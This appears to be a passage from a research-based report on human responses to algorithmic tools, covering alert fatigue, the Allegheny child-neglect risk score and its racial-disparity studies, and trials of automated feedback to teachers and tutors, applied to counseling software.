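One reason physicians miss important warnings is that they receive so many useless ones. Suppose a physician sees 100 warnings in a week and only five matter. She reads the first dozen carefully and finds nothing useful, which makes her less likely to read the next one. If she dismisses the rest unread, she saves time and is nearly always right, but she may not find out for days which warnings she should have heeded. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported this pattern among 112 primary care clinicians in 2017. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and less likely still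 when more of the reminders were repeats.

Most of the alerts in these studies came from fixed rules, and a good language model could probably leave out many of the pointless ones. But when real danger is rare, even accurate software produces many false alarms. A crisis line could have the same problem if its copilot suggests asking about suicide in every chat. After many such reminders, a counselor may delete the question without checking whether the client has hinted at suicide.

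### A risk score for reports of child neglect

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, anyone who suspects a child is in danger can call a hotline. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, screeners have consulted a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

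The screener first reviews the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. It draws on county records about everyone in the report, including earlier reports, court cases, time in jail and birth records. For each child, it estimates how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays only the family's highest. If a score is above 17 and a child in the family is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

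The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. But the score predicts removal from home, which is a decision by caseworkers and a court. Removal often follows harm, though it also depends on which families the authorities watch. CORE-MI has a similar limitation, since it predicts experts' labels rather than clients' progress.

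### What screeners did with wrong scores

After the launch, a technical fault made some records register as zero, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high, though most were only slightly off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

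The screeners took the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of reports, though not the same ones as before. The share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among the reports with the highest correct scores. But they didn't always follow the tool. They investigated only 66% of the reports that carried the high-risk notice, even though every exception needed a supervisor's approval. When the notice was a mistake, they investigated 57%.

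The screeners were best at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. The investigators, who don't see the score, later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others. Screeners were less likely to catch scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

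The screeners' resistance to the model clearly helped, but they may not have noticed any errors. They had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct, so a screener who formed her own opinion would tend to agree with the correct score even if she never looked at the displayed one. The change in decisions after the launch suggests that most screeners did look at the score and weighed it against their own view. The study also treats the model's corrected score as the right answer, although that score can be wrong about a child too.

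De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and they wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The same problem arises in counseling when trainees receive AI scores from their first session and never learn to judge a session without them.

### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

Overriding a score can also reintroduce prejudice. In Allegheny County, Black children were already more likely than white children to face an investigation, so researchers checked whether the screeners' discretion widened the gap.

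Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did the opposite. The team repeated its analysis after the county sent corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the new results, which the table uses.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
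|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

If the county had investigated every family with a high score and no others, the gap would have been about two and a half times as wide. The last row is hypothetical, since nobody planned to run the hotline without people. It also assumes many more investigations overall, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But the relative disparity would also have been larger using the score alone. The county would have investigated Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times when screeners decided.

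The new data reversed another original finding. In the first analysis, the score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than screeners using it, but in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compare screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, a report involving a Black child was about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points and cut the gap in removals from home by about half. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so they had an interest in the result, but the study covered a longer period than Cheng's team did, and the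 researchers checked that the gap hadn't already been shrinking.

These findings are probably compatible, though they seem to support opposite lessons. Cheng's team credits the screeners' overrides, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest improvement where the county investigates by default. Before the tool, screeners treated Black and white families with the same high score differently, and the default made them more consistent. But more Black families have high scores to begin with, so always following the tool would have widened the overall racial gap. The county seems to have done better with screeners who sometimes disagreed with the tool than it would have with either alone.

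*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment with a similar score in another county, where screeners saw the score for a random share of reports and there was no default decision. According to the summary by Rittenhouse and colleagues, fewer children later went to the hospital with injuries when screeners could see the score. The results suggest that the score let screeners concentrate on other details of the allegation. A feedback tool could help a supervisor in the same way if it did the counting so that she could listen to the client.

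### What the screeners knew and the tool didn't

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The workers said they overrode scores mainly because of what the caller had told them. For example, separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, and every report can raise the score. In one case, the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the workers decided to investigate because the caller was worried about a visiting relative whom the score didn't account for.

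Nobody checked how these children fared, so the examples show why workers disagreed with the tool but not how often they were right. But the workers could give reasons that someone else could examine. Similarly, if a counselor rejects a score because her client had mentioned a stockpile of pills, her supervisor can check that reason. The supervisor can't do that if the counselor says only that the software doesn't understand therapy.

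After years of daily use, most of the workers knew very little about how the tool produced its scores, and one asked the interviewer about it. The county publishes detailed documentation, but it deliberately told its own staff little so that they wouldn't manipulate the inputs. The staff experimented instead. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, and they ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Secrecy thus encouraged them to learn which inputs move the score, which is what someone would need to know to manipulate it. A clinic that hides its scoring rules from counselors can expect the same experimentation, and it will also give them a reason for distrust.

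Five of the 13 had never done their current job without the tool, so they already belonged to the new generation that De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered about. Kawakami and colleagues didn't measure whether those five caught fewer errors.

### The tool since then

The county still uses the tool and has updated the model several times. In 2018 it added the type of allegation as an input because workers had asked for it, so their objections improved the tool as well as individual decisions. Allegheny County DHS (2024) says screeners always have discretion over how to use the score.

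Several people have also filed civil rights complaints about the tool, and US Justice Department lawyers encouraged complaints about possible bias, according to the Associated Press (2023). NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of child removals, wrote in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple whose child the county had taken. The couple's lawyers say a caseworker told the couple that "the machine" had labeled them high-risk.

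That is an allegation, and the lawsuit names only people as defendants. But the county restricts the score to the screening stage, so caseworkers aren't supposed to see it. If the lawyers' account is accurate, someone outside that stage obtained the score and gave it to a family as the reason they lost their child. Counselors fear something similar when a clinic promises that practice scores will stay private.

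### Automated feedback on teaching

Feedback software for teachers works much like the tools for counselors. It transcribes a lesson, measures how much the teacher talks and counts useful "talk moves", such as asking students for their ideas or building on what a student said. Like a counselor's open questions and reflections, these moves get the other person to do more of the thinking.

Demszky, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*, summarize three earlier randomized trials in which only the instructor received the feedback:

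| Setting | What changed |
|---|---|
| Online mentoring | Mentors talked 5% less and built on students' ideas 10% more |
| A large online course | Instructors built on students' ideas 13% more |
| School classrooms | Teachers asked 20% more questions that probe students' thinking, but nothing else changed |

The classroom trial, which involved 523 mathematics and science teachers in Utah, is the one most like a clinic, because the teachers were employees with full schedules. Interviews showed that some did not know the feedback existed. Others doubted its accuracy, worried about data security or had no time for it. Counselors give the same reasons, even though nobody had scored these teachers' empathy. The 20% gain is an average that probably includes many teachers who never opened a report, so those who read it may have changed more.

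The newest trial is also the largest with beginners. It took place in 2024 on Schoolhouse.world, a free platform where volunteers, mostly high school students, teach mathematics to small groups online. Demszky and colleagues randomly assigned 1,030 tutors to receive feedback or none. Before their next session, tutors in the feedback groups saw their share of the talking, a few moments from their transcripts and, about half the time, suggestions written by GPT-4 Turbo. Tutors who hadn't opened the feedback by a day before that session got an email reminder.

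| Measure | Without feedback | Change with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor asks for learners' ideas, per hour | 17.2 | +1.4 (8%) |
| Tutor builds on a learner's words, per hour | 5.9 | +0.5 (9%) |
| Learners explain their reasoning, per hour | 1.6 | +0.2 (15%) |
| Tutor's share of speaking time | 91.5% | None |

These effects are small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, but they come from comparing everyone offered the feedback with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they opened it. Many tutors in the second half of the trial also didn't receive all of their feedback because of delivery problems. The result for learners' reasoning is the most convincing because the software measured it from what the learners said and the tutors never saw that measure. They couldn't have been adjusting their teaching to score well on it, as participants in the CARE trial might have been.

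But the learners didn't do better on practice tests, attend more often or rate the sessions higher, and the tutors still did more than 90% of the talking. In interviews, tutors said the main obstacle was that they asked better questions and nobody answered. A counselor can run into the same problem with a withdrawn client.

All 17 tutors interviewed said they had read their feedback, usually for two to five minutes, though five spent less time on it over the weeks. A staff member of the platform conducted the interviews, which may have made the answers more favorable. Fourteen tutors found the written suggestions useful, but 13 had never acted on the highlighted moments from their own transcripts, and several considered that part redundant. Links to the transcript are essential for disputing a score, but these tutors had little to dispute because the moments mostly illustrated what they had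 done well. A developer who tracks only clicks could easily conclude that nobody needs the links.

Three tutors independently said they had stopped asking "Do you have any questions?" and now asked "What questions do you have?" The researchers' instructions to GPT-4 Turbo contained almost exactly that wording. The advice is good, but the tutors' shared phrasing suggests that the CARE participant who feared becoming a "generic text counselor" had reason to worry.

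### Whether private feedback works better

Developers of these tools usually assume that teachers accept feedback more readily when no one else can see it. None of the four trials tested this by comparing private reports with reports that a principal could read.

The Schoolhouse trial came closest. For a third of the tutors, the learners also saw what share of the last session the tutor had spent talking. This didn't detectably change how the tutors taught. The learners in those groups were slightly more likely to recommend the sessions, but that may be chance, since the researchers compared several ratings. Letting learners see one number seems harmless. But the tutors were volunteers whom learners couldn't fire, so the trial can't show how an employee would react if her manager saw the number.

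Another reason the tutors generally received the feedback well may be that it posed little risk to them. *Mistakes Help Us Grow* (2023) cites an earlier study in which mathematics teachers also received such feedback well. A counselor whose scores could affect her caseload has more reason to look for faults in the scores.

### Occupational therapists and the client relationship

Many counselors object that AI will damage their relationship with clients. Occupational therapists, who help people regain everyday abilities after an illness or injury, also rely on that relationship. Lee and Jung (2025), in *Knowledge, attitudes and practices (KAP) toward artificial intelligence in rehabilitation*, surveyed 224 of them in Korea online in the summer of 2025. Sixty percent disagreed that AI weakens the relationship, 14% agreed and the rest were neutral. Only a quarter feared that AI might replace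 them, although other health professionals have reported that diagnostic software threatens their identity.

This wasn't because they thought AI was good with people. In the same survey, 60% agreed that AI lacks flexibility and has limited ability to empathize, and 88% thought it needs human supervision. They seem to have pictured AI as a tool that stays out of the conversation. That fits their experience, since 69% had looked up professional information with ChatGPT but only 10% had used AI to support communication with clients.

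Lee and Jung recruited through social media, so people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Some of the averages they report don't match the answers listed beside them, though the figures on the relationship are consistent. The survey suggests that professionals who value the relationship don't necessarily see AI as a threat to it, but it doesn't show how they would feel about software that records the session and grades their part in it.

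### What carries over to counseling

The professions differ in what the software judges and in how soon anyone can tell that it was wrong.

| Tool | Whom the advice concerns | Who sees it | Cost of a mistake | How soon the user can find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alert | The patient | The prescriber | Injury, or a needless change of drug | Often at once, from the patient's chart |
| Allegheny score | The family | Screener and supervisor | A child left in danger, or a needless investigation | Weeks or months later, if ever |
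| Feedback on teaching | The teacher | Usually only the teacher | A lesson spent on a useless technique | Partly in the next lesson |
| Feedback on a counseling session | The counselor | Depends on the clinic | Poor learning, or damage to her standing | At once for a mislabeled sentence, perhaps never for empathy |
| Live suggestion | The client | The counselor, then the client | A bad reply to someone in distress | Partly from the client's next message |

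Alert overload applies most directly to live suggestions and risk warnings, because a counselor in a chat has as little time as a physician writing a prescription. It applies less to a weekly report, which she can read when no client is waiting. But she will learn to skim even a weekly report if it lists 80 corrections.

The teaching trials are the best guide to what session feedback can achieve. A clinic that introduces it should expect counselors to use the recommended techniques perhaps 10 or 20% more often, but shouldn't assume that clients will benefit. Teachers and counselors can both try a new kind of question and see whether people say more. But clients who talk more aren't always getting better, just as the tutors' learners explained more of their reasoning without doing better on tests.

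The physicians' enthusiasm for AI is relevant to counselors only when it comes to paperwork. The Allegheny studies concern decisions about families, but they are more useful because they show what people need to resist a machine well. The screeners had their own information, the training to interpret it and the authority to disagree. An experienced counselor who can replay her session has at least the information and the training. A trainee may lack the training, and a clinic can take away either counselor's authority to disagree. A manager who has only a list of fidelity scores is in the weakest position, because she has no recordings to check them against.
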